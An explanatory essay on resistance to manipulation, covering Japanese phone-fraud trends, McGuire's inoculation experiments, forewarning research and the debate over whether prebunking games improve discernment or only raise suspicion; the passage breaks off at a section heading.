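# How people learn to resist manipulation, and whether a superhuman persuader could outpace them

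## What resistance to manipulation is and how it is measured

Resistance to manipulation is the ability to keep one's own judgement when someone tries to change it by deceit or trickery. People gain it from warnings, from explanations of how a trick works, or from repeated exposure to the same trick.

A telephone fraud in Japan shows how resistance can develop. The caller opened with "ore ore" ("it's me, it's me"), posed as a relative in trouble and asked for money at once. Police counted 6,504 such cases in 2003, and the caller got the money in 4,319 of them, according to The Japan Times' *'It's me' phone scam successful two out of three calls* (2004). The true success rate was surely lower, since people who hang up on a caller seldom report it. Newspapers and police publicised the fraud, but at first it kept growing. Reported cases more than doubled in 2004, to 14,459, of which 8,832 used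 an invented traffic accident, according to the Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2005* (2005). A year later the accident story had lost most of its usefulness, and cases using it had fallen 86 percent to 1,248, according to the ministry's *White paper on crime 2006* (2006).

The swindlers had switched from the accident story to others. In 2005 their most common story was that the relative stood accused of groping a passenger on public transport. The *White paper on crime 2007* (2007) from Japan's Ministry of Justice records that in 2006 it was that the relative had embezzled money at work. Reported cases of transfer fraud as a whole fell by only 16 percent between 2004 and 2005, far less than cases using the accident story.

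It is hard to say how much of this was learning. The ministry credited both public education and a crackdown on illegally traded bank accounts and mobile phones. Cases dropped by another 64.2 percent in 2009, after what The Japan Times (2010) described as an all-out police campaign backed by banks. They then rose from 6,888 in 2010 to 13,828 in 2015, according to *Special Fraud in 2015* by Japan's National Police Agency, although part of the rise came from the agency widening its categories in 2010. By 2025 the main scam was a call from someone posing as a police officer, with losses of 98.5 billion yen. Adnkronos' *Fake Police Scams in Tokyo Down Nearly 40 Pct in Jan.-May* reports a sharp fall in Tokyo since then. But the Tokyo police had just added a feature to their crime-prevention app that blocks international calls, which can reduce fraud without teaching anyone to resist it.

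This history raises two questions. How fast does a population learn to resist a technique after its public exposure, when someone describes it openly so that people can learn of it before they meet it? And can a persuader change techniques faster than people learn? A technique is a repeatable way of influencing people, such as a false deadline, an appeal to fear or a forged request from a boss. The Japanese swindlers kept one technique, the relative in trouble, and changed the story. Researchers who study phishing, fraud by email that imitates a trusted sender, use the word "lure" for the story that gets someone to click. A new lure is easy to make and a new technique is presumably harder to find, so it matters a lot whether people have learned to resist the lure or the technique. The persuader's speed matters too. Those swindlers replaced their main story within about a year. A superhuman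 persuader, meaning a system that changes minds or behaviour more effectively than the best human persuaders, might need far less time.

### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, while honest persuasion gives them good reasons. Technique alone often does not distinguish the two. For example, a deadline is honest if the offer really ends on Friday, and a frightening message is honest if the danger is real and not exaggerated.

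It is hard to say whether a true but one-sided argument is manipulative. Suppose a pension adviser truthfully tells a client that a fund beat the market last year and has below-average fees, but leaves out that she cannot withdraw her money for fifteen years. In his defence, he said nothing false, she could have asked, and everyone who argues for something chooses which facts to present. But he chose his facts to make her falsely believe that the fund suits her, and his method would stop working if she could see what he was doing.

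Whether one-sided speech is manipulative seems to depend on what the listener thinks the speaker is doing. A defence lawyer is as one-sided as the adviser, but the jury knows this and also hears the prosecution, while the adviser passes for neutral. On this view, the same sentences can be honest from one speaker and manipulative from another, which makes it hard to measure manipulation by checking facts. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, adds to the difficulty. A listener who checks thirty true claims one by one will find nothing wrong with any of them and still not know what the speaker left out.

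### From knowing a technique to resisting it

People acquire resistance in four ways. The first is inoculation, which the social psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. It exposes people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack together with its refutation. Prebunking applies inoculation to misinformation by warning people of a false claim or misleading technique before they meet it. The second is persuasion knowledge, which is what people believe about who tries to persuade them, why, with what techniques, and how to respond. They pick up much of it from everyday encounters with salespeople and advertisements. The third is habituation, in which people respond less to something they meet repeatedly. It requires no understanding, and it also weakens their response to useful things such as safety warnings. The fourth is falling for a trick. Someone who sends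 money to a scammer posing as their grandson, or clicks on a test phishing email from their IT department, finds out afterwards how the trick worked.

Whichever route people take, they must know the technique, notice that someone is using it now, want to resist, and be able to. Japanese police forces have questioned fraud victims, and the answers show people failing at each of these steps.

Knowing about a fraud does not always protect people from it. Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) found that 92.5 percent of the victims of "It's me" fraud in 2021 had known the method. But such figures can overstate how much victims knew. Of 104 victims in Shiga Prefectural Police's *Points for Prevention from a Survey of Special-Fraud Victims* (2023), 100 had heard of this kind of fraud, but only 23 of those knew the particular method used on them. One victim told Aichi Prefectural Police (2023) that "It's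 me" fraud meant a call from a son, so a call from a grandson could not be fraud. Protection against techniques or arguments that were not in the training is called transfer, and it failed here even though the caller had only claimed to be a different relative.

People can know about a form of manipulation and still not notice it when it happens to them. In Yamanashi Prefectural Police's *Survey Results* (2024), 80 percent of 65 victims had known telephone fraud well, yet 77 percent of the 65 had not thought of it at all during the call.

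The wish to resist manipulation depends on a sense of danger, which most fraud victims lacked. In Nagano Prefectural Police's *Survey of Telephone-Fraud Victims in 2025* (2026), 204 of 226 victims had believed that they would not be fooled. During the call, the wish to resist also competes with the wish to help a family member. The Nippon.com article *It's Me Again* describes interviews with 334 past victims, many of whom remembered feeling shocked, pressured to act quickly and focused on helping their relative.

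Even a suspicious person may be unable to detect a scam. About 90 percent of those 334 said the voice was too much like their own son's or grandson's for them to see through it. Others in the Aichi survey became confused after several accomplices called in a row. A second opinion would help, but nearly nine in ten of the Nagano victims consulted nobody, mostly because they believed the caller. About a tenth of those who consulted nobody did so because he had told them to keep quiet.

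Knowing the method may still protect people, because the surveys cover only victims and leave out everyone who knew the method and hung up. If knowing made no difference, victims would be as likely to know the "It's me" method as other people their age. If 97 percent of people that age knew it (an invented figure), Aichi's 92.5 percent would mean that people who knew the method fell for it at about 0.38 times the rate of people who did not. If only 92.5 percent knew it, the same result would mean that knowing gave no protection. Police surveys alone do not show which is the case. The American issue brief *Exposed to Scams* (2019) is more useful because it includes people who got away. It found that 9 percent of those who had heard of a scam before it reached them lost money, against 34 percent of those who had not. This does not prove that knowledge made the difference, since people who follow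 news about scams may be warier to begin with.

### Two kinds of fading

Studies of persuasion often report that an effect "faded", which can mean two nearly opposite things. In protection decay, a person's resistance weakens over time as they forget the warning, and the old technique works on them again. Forgetting is common enough that a committee's research review, published by the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, lists it among the main obstacles to scam prevention. In technique wear-out, a technique loses its effect as its targets learn of it or tire of it.

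Researchers measure decay by training people once, then testing them with the same technique after increasing delays. They measure wear-out by tracking one technique's success rate in a population over time. The decline of the accident story between 2004 and 2005 looks like wear-out. Decay may have contributed to the rise in Japanese fraud after 2010, and The Japan Times' *Telephone swindlers adapt, old folks don't* (2011) noted that the media had lost interest in the subject. But new stories and wider police categories would also raise the totals, so the totals alone are not enough to separate these causes.

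### Measuring resistance

The drop from 34 percent to 9 percent in *Exposed to Scams* can be reported as 25 percentage points or as a relative reduction of 74 percent, because 25 is 74 percent of 34. If a scam instead caught 0.34 percent of uninformed people and 0.09 percent of informed people, the relative reduction would still be 74 percent, but the difference would be only a quarter of a percentage point, or one person in 400. Relative reductions therefore make small effects on rare events sound large. Percentage points can make an effect sound negligible even when it involves many people. If a fraudster calls ten million people, a quarter of a point is 25,000 victims.

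Fraud studies can measure losses, but many experiments use ratings instead, such as how reliable a headline seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Scales differ between studies, so researchers convert the results to a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores within a group. If untrained people rate false headlines 3.4 on average, trained people rate them 3.0, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then d is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. By the rough convention of the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.25 means that the average trained person is more sceptical than about 60 percent of untrained people, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect. The same 0.4-point shift gives a larger d among people whose ratings vary less.

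Neither number measures whether people judge better. The psychologist Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that a person can reject more misinformation either by telling good information from bad more accurately or by growing more sceptical of everything. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Discernment is how well a person tells misleading messages from sound ones. Response bias is a person's general readiness to accept or reject messages.

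The theory pictures a person to whom every headline seems false to some degree. False headlines seem falser on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the person rejects whatever lies beyond some cut-off. Discernment, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. (Cohen's d compares two groups of people; d′ compares two kinds of message.) Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from two observed rates. The hit rate H is the share of false headlines that the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of true headlines that the person rejects:

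d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Under this convention, a negative c means a tendency to reject.

Suppose that two groups take different courses on misleading headlines, and a third group takes none.

| Group | False headlines rejected (H) | True headlines rejected (F) | Discernment d′ | Response bias c |
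|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Course A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Course B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

For course A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c is zero because the two terms cancel. For course B, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and c is −½ × (0.84 + 0) = −0.42. A study that showed people only false headlines would measure the same gain of 14 percentage points for both courses. But course A doubled its pupils' discernment, while course B's pupils are barely better judges than people who took no course and are just more inclined to reject headlines. Psychologists still dispute which of the two courses real prebunking resembles.

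The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width. Researchers who doubt that assumption plot H against F for every possible cut-off, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The closer the curve comes to the corner where H is 100 percent and F is zero, the better the discernment, regardless of where a person puts the cut-off.

Course B does more harm when false messages are rare. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, studied articles on crowd-written investment sites and, with a deliberately strict classifier, identified 2.8 percent of them as fake. At that rate, 28 of 1,000 articles would be fake, and pupils of either course would reject about 22 of them. Course A's pupils would also reject about 194 sound articles, and course B's about 486. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*,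 similarly worry that people who learn from fraud education how common fraud is may stop investing altogether, even in honest investments, and retire poorer.

Something close to course B seems to have happened on those investment sites. An undercover whistle-blower had helped the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identify 171 paid articles containing deliberately false information about 47 companies. Trading in the shares rose by over 50 percent more in the three days after a fake article than after a genuine one, and the fakes raised the smallest firms' share prices by an average of 8 percent over six months before the gain reversed. When the SEC's investigation became public, trading in response to all articles on the sites, including legitimate ones, fell by 5.2 percent. The later version of the study, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*,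 reports a fall in trading volume of 23.5 percent for small firms.

Readers also began to write "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but they were no more likely to do so under the fake articles than under the others. Comments are a crude test of judgement, and trading volume measures how people react rather than what they believe. Still, both suggest a shift in response bias with little or no gain in discernment. The suspicion spread to Motley Fool, a rival site outside the investigation, but not to the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*, whose articles moved trading as much as before.

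## How inoculation works: warning and refutation

William McGuire began research on inoculation in the years after the Korean War, starting with beliefs that almost nobody disputes. Some American prisoners had chosen to stay with their captors, and many people at home blamed brainwashing. Most psychologists who studied persuasion were then looking for ways to make messages more convincing, but McGuire wanted to know what makes people harder to convince.

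McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. A woman who has never heard a case against brushing her teeth, for example, is very sure that she should brush them. But she has no practice in defending the belief and perhaps only a vague idea of the reasons for it, so a serious article against it may badly shake her confidence. McGuire called such beliefs cultural truisms. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) compared a person who holds them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first virus arrives.

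On McGuire's view, giving someone more reasons to brush her teeth should help little if she is already certain that she should, because she has no cause to pay attention. He wanted inoculation to act like the weakened virus in a vaccine, which is strong enough to stimulate the body's defences but too weak to overwhelm them.

### McGuire's experiment

McGuire recruited 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois and picked four health beliefs that students there accepted as truisms: that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that they should see a doctor once a year, that they should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early, and that penicillin had been of great benefit to mankind. To hide his purpose, he told the students he was developing a test of analytic thinking for choosing government staff and asked them to underline the crucial clause in each paragraph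 they read.

The students read messages of about 600 words. A supportive defence gave two arguments for the belief, while a refutational defence named two arguments against it and refuted them. For the yearly check-up, one refutational version answered the objections that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attack claimed that modern research was beginning to undermine the belief, and developed two arguments against it in detail. These were either the arguments the student had just seen refuted or new ones, such as that check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs and lead them to put off seeing a doctor until the next appointment.

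Afterwards the students rated their agreement with each belief from 1 to 15. The average was 12.44 for beliefs they had read nothing about. The table gives the averages for students who read a defence first and then an attack.

| Defence before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
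| Supportive and refutational | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered students' belief by 2.50 points, a large drop for at most ten minutes' reading. The refutational defence prevented nearly all of this loss when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but none of it when the arguments were new. The supportive defence alone had an effect too small to rule out chance. Only students who had read both kinds of defence resisted new arguments reasonably well, losing about half as much as undefended students.

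### Threat and refutational preemption

Researchers who built on McGuire's work distinguish two parts of an inoculation message. Threat is the recognition that a belief that seemed safe is open to attack. Refutational preemption raises specific counterarguments and answers them in advance.

In theory, the warning and the refutations work together. The woman who never doubted tooth-brushing reads that some people argue against it and realises that her belief is less secure than she thought. That motivates her to look for reasons and replies. The refutations give her some replies and show her how to answer this kind of attack. When a real attack comes, she argues back in her head, which psychologists call counterarguing, instead of simply accepting it.

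McGuire's results fit this account. When no attack followed, students who received the supportive message were surer of the belief than those who received no message (an average of 13.48 against 12.44), yet the message protected them poorly. The refutational message did not make students surer (11.30), and it helped them only when the belief was attacked. So inoculation does something other than strengthen conviction, and asking people how certain they feel after a lesson is a poor way to find out whether it will protect them.

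The other evidence comes from combining the two messages. Against new arguments, the supportive message alone saved 0.60 points and the refutational message alone saved 0.02, but together they saved 1.31. McGuire inferred that the refutation unsettled students enough to make them take the supportive arguments seriously. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because he reported no measure of how threatened students felt or what they thought while reading the attack. Students who read both messages had also spent twice as long on the defence.

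Later researchers did measure threat, usually by questionnaire, and their results give the theory little support. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 tests and found no significant increase in resistance where people felt more threatened. In an experiment reported in *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), messages meant to protect people's New Year resolutions produced the usual sense of threat but did not improve people's attitude to the resolution, their confidence in keeping it or their intention to do so.

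The failure with resolutions may be a special case. People often break a resolution because they are tired or hungry, not because they heard an argument against it, so prepared replies don't help them. Banas and Richards (2017) raised the broader doubt that the standard questions may measure apprehension when what matters is the motivation to defend a belief. If so, the theory could still be right, but a theory whose main component is hard to measure is also hard to refute. For now, the evidence that inoculation works is stronger than the evidence that threat is the reason.

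### Refuting one argument and meeting another

In McGuire's table, the figure drops from 12.16 for people who met an argument they had seen refuted to 9.96 for people who met a new one. A persuader who could switch to new arguments would get past the defence that refutation provides.

McGuire had reason to doubt his own result, because two earlier experiments had come out differently. In one of them, Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) found that refuting some arguments against a belief also protected it against others. The earlier experiments left two days or a week between defence and attack, whereas in the new one the attack followed immediately. McGuire suggested that people who have never had to defend a truism need time to find their own arguments. He expected their motivation to fade with still more time, so protection against new arguments would rise for a while and then fall.

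Banas and Rains's meta-analysis supports the earlier experiments. Inoculated people resisted the later attack better than people who had received no message, with an average effect of d = 0.43, so the average inoculated person held on to the belief more firmly than about two-thirds of those who had received no message. Inoculation also worked better than supportive messages, and it worked about equally well whether it refuted the arguments in the later attack or different ones.

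Pfau, Kenski and colleagues (1990) tested two messages during the 1988 US presidential election, when Republicans were attacking the Democratic candidate as soft on crime. One message answered this charge directly, while the "different" message set out the candidate's platform and immediate goals. The two gave comparable protection.

The meta-analysis does not support McGuire's idea that resistance grows for a time after inoculation. Resistance was about the same immediately afterward as after a moderate delay, and it declined after roughly two weeks. Pooling the studies could hide some of the rise he predicted, since he expected it only for new arguments and only when people had read no supportive message. Even so, protection can't be relied on to grow by itself after the lesson.

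The equal result for old and new arguments is encouraging, but it shows only narrow transfer, because the new arguments in these studies attacked the same belief as the refuted ones. A pensioner who has learned to distrust the accident story, and then also hangs up on a caller with the embezzlement story, shows about this much transfer. Recognising an unfamiliar technique in a different setting would require broader transfer. McGuire also cautioned that he had tested only one type of attack, an authoritative text that students had to read, and that persuasion by friends or an authority figure in the room might have a different effect.

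Equal protection also raises a problem for the theory. If it makes little difference which arguments the lesson refuted, the specific replies can't account for most of the protection. Most of it must come from something more general, perhaps practice in arguing back or just the warning that an attack is coming.

### A warning without a refutation

Psychologists have tested that last possibility by warning people that a message is coming without telling them how to answer it. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled such experiments and excluded inoculation studies. In a typical experiment, participants learned that within 15 minutes they would hear an argument against their view. Some also learned that the speaker meant to change their minds.

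Across 17 studies, people who were warned about a message were less persuaded by it than people who were not (d = 0.38). But in seven comparisons, warned people still moved somewhat closer to the speaker's position than people who had heard no message (d = 0.21).

The figure of 0.38 is close to Banas and Rains's 0.43, which suggests that a good part of inoculation's short-run effect comes from the warning it contains. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different topics and different attacks. It also doesn't show how long a warning lasts without refutation, since in the forewarning studies the message came within minutes. A brief warning could work as well as a refutation after five minutes and be useless after five days.

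Wood and Quinn's results are also the best evidence for the counterarguing step. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants, four of them by telling college students about a planned university policy, such as a compulsory final examination, that would start either at once or years later. The warning produced strong resistance when the topic mattered (d = 0.92) and had practically no effect when it did not (d = 0.01). Keeping people busy with other tasks between the warning and the message also removed the benefit on average, in six experiments. Both findings make sense if the warning works by prompting people to think up objections, which they do only if they care and have the chance.

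One rival explanation, reactance, is that people resist because they resent attempts to limit their freedom of thought. If so, a warning that someone intends to persuade them should produce more resistance than a warning that gives only the topic and the speaker's position. Wood and Quinn found almost no difference (0.45 against 0.42).

Telephone swindlers can keep victims busy by hurrying them and passing them from one accomplice to the next, so a warning they heard earlier may do little to help them during the call.

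A warning can even move people towards the persuader's position before they hear the message (d = 0.37 across 20 studies that measured opinions at that point). The shift was large when the warning announced an expert speaker (0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04), although only three studies used a peer. It was larger still when people were told that earlier audiences had found the message convincing (0.88).

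Wood and Quinn propose that people who expect to lose the argument give way in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. Two findings count against the alternative explanation that they move to the middle to seem open-minded. If that were the reason, the shift should be largest when they expect to discuss their views with someone, but it appeared mainly when they expected to answer a private questionnaire. People also did not move to the middle when they knew only the topic and not which side the speaker would take.

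The concession seems shallow. When experimenters said the message was cancelled, opinions returned almost to where they had been. Once people had heard the message, it no longer mattered whether the warning had called the speaker an expert. On subjects that affected them directly, people moved away from the speaker's position even before hearing the message. Still, anyone who warns the public about an exceptionally gifted persuader, human or AI, has some reason to add that people can resist.

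### Where the vaccine analogy holds and where it misleads

Inoculation against persuasion resembles vaccination in some important ways. A belief that has never been challenged can fall at the first serious attack. A small, controlled exposure to opposing arguments can protect the belief without visibly changing it at the time, but the protection wears off.

The vaccine analogy is misleading about memory. After a vaccination, the immune system keeps cells that recognise the virus and act automatically. A person who has read a refutation has to remember it and see that it applies to what she is hearing now. Vaccines also seldom help someone who is already ill, but when some of McGuire's students read the refutation after the attack, it restored the belief about as well as an earlier refutation had protected it (12.31 against 12.16). McGuire had expected the order to matter, and thought it still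 might if more than a single session separated the refutation from the attack.

The analogy also leaves out motivation. An immune system responds to a vaccine whether or not the patient cares about the disease, but warnings had almost no effect on subjects that people did not care about. A public campaign against a manipulative technique may therefore work best on people who already feel at risk from it, and the surveys of Japanese fraud victims suggest that many people who should feel at risk do not.

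Taken literally, the analogy would limit inoculation to truisms, since only they have been sheltered from attack. McGuire expected contested opinions to behave differently. He thought that people who knew their view was under attack would welcome supportive arguments, but might avoid refutations that reminded them how strong the other side's case was. Later studies suggest that he was too cautious. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Szybillo and Heslin, 1973) tested defences on a controversial marketing issue, and refutation again did better than support, though both worked. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) had people defend a contested belief in a group and also found an inoculating effect.

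The most serious problem with the comparison to a vaccine is that an argument against a belief may be correct, whereas a virus harms whoever catches it. One of McGuire's four truisms, that people should have a yearly chest X-ray, turned out to be poor advice, and health authorities later gave up the practice for the general population. A student he had successfully inoculated on that point would have been slower to accept the better view, yet an experiment that measures only whether a belief survives an attack would count that student as a success. McGuire knew his messages on both sides were propaganda, and he told the students so at the end.

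## Prebunking: better judgement or more suspicion

Refuting false claims one at a time is slow, because someone has to notice each claim, write a reply and get it to people before the claim reaches them. By then the manipulator may have switched to another claim. Psychologists who apply inoculation to misinformation have therefore shifted from refuting particular claims to teaching people to recognise the techniques that many claims share, as Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*.

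One common lesson covers emotional language, wording that stirs up more fear or anger than the facts justify. Another covers the false dilemma, which presents two choices and hides the rest, as in "either we close the border or the hospitals collapse". A third covers scapegoating, which blames one group for a problem with many causes. Someone who learns to spot the false dilemma in the border claim should be able to spot it later in a claim about taxes. A manipulator who only rewrote the message, as the Japanese swindlers did, would then gain little, however fast he worked, and would have to find a new technique.

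The games and videos that teach people about manipulation techniques apply recent extensions of inoculation theory in novel ways, according to the systematic review *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026). McGuire's students had a particular belief to defend, such as the value of brushing their teeth, whereas someone who learns about techniques has to work out for herself which later messages are false. Measuring how much she resists is therefore not enough, because she may also be resisting messages that are true.

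### What the games and videos contain

The best-known tool is Bad News, a free browser game that Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) presented in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*. The player is a fake-news producer who chooses what to post, trying to gain followers and stay credible, with a meter for each. She learns six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotions, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting critics, and trolling (provoking people online to cause outrage). She earns a badge for each technique and wins by using all six, which takes about 15 minutes. She loses if her credibility reaches zero.

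Each scene in Bad News is meant to contain a weak dose of manipulation, too mild and obvious to mislead the player. More than a million people have played the game. Go Viral!, a shorter game supported by the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations, covers three techniques common in false claims about COVID-19.

An inoculation video takes less effort, since people only have to watch. As Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* explains, such a video follows inoculation theory by warning viewers that others will try to manipulate them and teaching them how to spot it. A video on false dilemmas might first warn viewers that people online will try to force a choice on them. It could then show a child telling his father to buy him a toy or admit that he doesn't love him, and point out that the father can love his son without buying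 the toy.

Lu and colleagues classed games and videos as active prebunking, and infographics and courses as passive. They found that passive prebunking reduced belief in misinformation at least as much as active prebunking (d = 0.43 against 0.27, a difference that could be due to chance). This doesn't support the theory that people learn more from making up manipulative posts than from watching or reading.

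### The first results

Roozenbeek and van der Linden invited people who played Bad News online to rate the reliability of five tweets and headlines from 1 to 7, before and after the game. About 14,000 did so. Their ratings of the three false items fell by at least d = 0.30, while those of the two true items barely changed (d = 0.04 or less). But the study had no comparison group, so part of the change could have come from rating the same items twice.

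Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, added a comparison group. Of their 198 participants, 96 played Bad News and the rest played Tetris. Ratings of false tweets fell further among the Bad News players (d = 0.60).

Later studies found smaller effects on average. The preprint *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Inoculation made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35) and made people less likely to say they would share it (d = 0.23). Lu and colleagues found almost the same effect on credibility, 0.36, in 31 studies. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and a standard correction for this cut the effect to 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

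These figures cover only misleading content, so they cannot show whether the lessons improved discernment or only shifted response bias.

### More suspicion, or better judgement?

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) tried to separate better judgement from more suspicion. They collected the raw data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, all by the research group behind the games. For two of the papers, the researchers had gathered ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the report.

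Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discernment as the area under each participant's ROC curve, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Between the first and second test, players' discernment rose slightly (d = 0.17). It also rose by an average of 0.09 in the groups that had played Tetris or no game, and the difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Suspicion rose by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in the comparison groups, a difference of 0.41 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

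The original studies seemed to show better judgement because, as Roozenbeek and van der Linden had pointed out, ratings fell for the false items and hardly at all for the true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham replied that growing suspicion alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that people reject 50 percent of false headlines and 2 percent of true ones, because the true ones are easy. If they tighten their cut-off for believing a headline by half a standard deviation, they will reject 69 percent of the false headlines and 7 percent of the true ones. They seem to have learned to spot fakes, because rejections rose by 19 points for false headlines and only 5 for true ones. But they have only become stricter, and their ability to tell true headlines from false ones (a d′ of 2) is unchanged.

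Another weakness of the first study was that its true items came from major news events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale before playing. The researchers had made up the false items, so players had room to doubt them. A game can more easily lower people's trust in an unfamiliar claim than in something they know has happened.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), an independent team, repeated the comparison with Tetris in four separate groups of psychology undergraduates in Canada, using eight true tweets instead of three. Across the 353 participants in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Bad News lowered belief in false tweets by d = 0.58 and in true tweets by d = 0.51. Discernment did not improve, and the data were about eight times as probable if the game had no effect on discernment as if it had one. The researchers couldn't tell whether true tweets now seemed less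 true to players or whether players only used the rating scale more harshly.

Extra suspicion does harm if people are already too suspicious. According to the slides *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, people generally tell true news from false quite well, and in 203 of 303 results they erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that wrongly rejecting the evidence for a vaccine can do more damage than believing that phone masts cause COVID-19.

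### The larger reanalysis

The developers' side responded with far more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

The two analyses differ in size and method. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had eight groups of players and five comparison groups, about 17,000 people, of whom more than three-quarters came from the online survey that had no comparison group. They scored each person, averaged the scores by experiment, and then compared the average of the players' groups with that of the comparison groups. Only four of the eight groups of players had a comparison group from the same experiment. Their published figures imply that the true difference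 in discernment could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so they had not shown that the games fail to improve judgement.

Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects of all the experiments together. Each experiment can have its own effect, but the model pulls imprecise results towards the overall average, so a small, noisy study can't distort the results much. With so much data, they could detect a gain that the earlier analysis would have missed.

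Sander van der Linden, who helped to create Bad News, and Stephan Lewandowsky, who has worked on inoculation videos, were among the researchers who did the analysis. Their involvement is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, and the psychologist Stafford points out that the team preregistered the analysis and published its data and code. His concern is that the experiments all come from the same extended research group. If their test items shared a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise once someone has pointed out the signs, combining all 33 experiments would not correct it. He concludes that 33 similar experiments should not count for 33 times as much as one contrary result from elsewhere.

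The larger analysis does show that growing suspicion cannot explain everything the group found. On the group's own tests, people who had the training were better at telling reliable from unreliable news. This result doesn't show whether they would also do better on other researchers' tests or with the news they actually read.

Another pooled analysis of similar size reached the opposite conclusion. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, again separating discernment from response bias. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people more suspicious but no better at discernment. Financial incentives improved discernment without adding suspicion, which suggests that people sometimes judge badly because they don't try very hard.

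| Analysis | Evidence on discernment | Discernment | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | 8 groups of players, 5 comparison groups | No clear gain (d = 0.08) | Rose (d = 0.41) |
| Lu and colleagues | 12 studies | Rose (d = 0.20) | Not separated out |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments | Rose | No rise |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* | 30 experiments | No gain | Rose |

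The result of Lu and colleagues isn't independent support for Simchon and colleagues. Only 12 of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues reviewed allowed them to measure discernment, and those 12 came from five papers, at least four of which van der Linden co-wrote. They also measured discernment as the gap between ratings of true and false news, which can widen when people merely become stricter, as in the example above. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) criticised the meta-analysis in a letter, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, and the journal has issued a correction to the analysis.

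The evidence that Bad News in particular improves judgement remains weak. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists 14 experiments on the game analysed with ROC curves. Six found a significant gain in discernment in at least one group, but in five of these the gain was below 0.2. In ten of the 12 experiments with a figure for response bias, at least some players became more suspicious.

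The exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, whose discernment rose by d = 0.45. Every participant rated headline set A before the game and set B afterwards, so set B may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them. Neither discernment nor suspicion changed significantly. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but could easily have missed one of 0.10, and two of the three authors had written the original critique, so this experiment does not settle the question either.

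The developers have changed the game to address this problem. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including van der Linden, had some players of Bad News also do exercises with feedback. Seabrooke and colleagues list figures for one of these experiments, which had 2,558 participants. Suspicion rose by 0.35 among people who only played and by 0.16 among those who also did the exercises. Discernment rose by 0.06 with the exercises and did not improve without them. Feedback therefore seems to be a good way to limit the rise in suspicion, though the gain in judgement was tiny.

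### Spotting a trick and judging a claim

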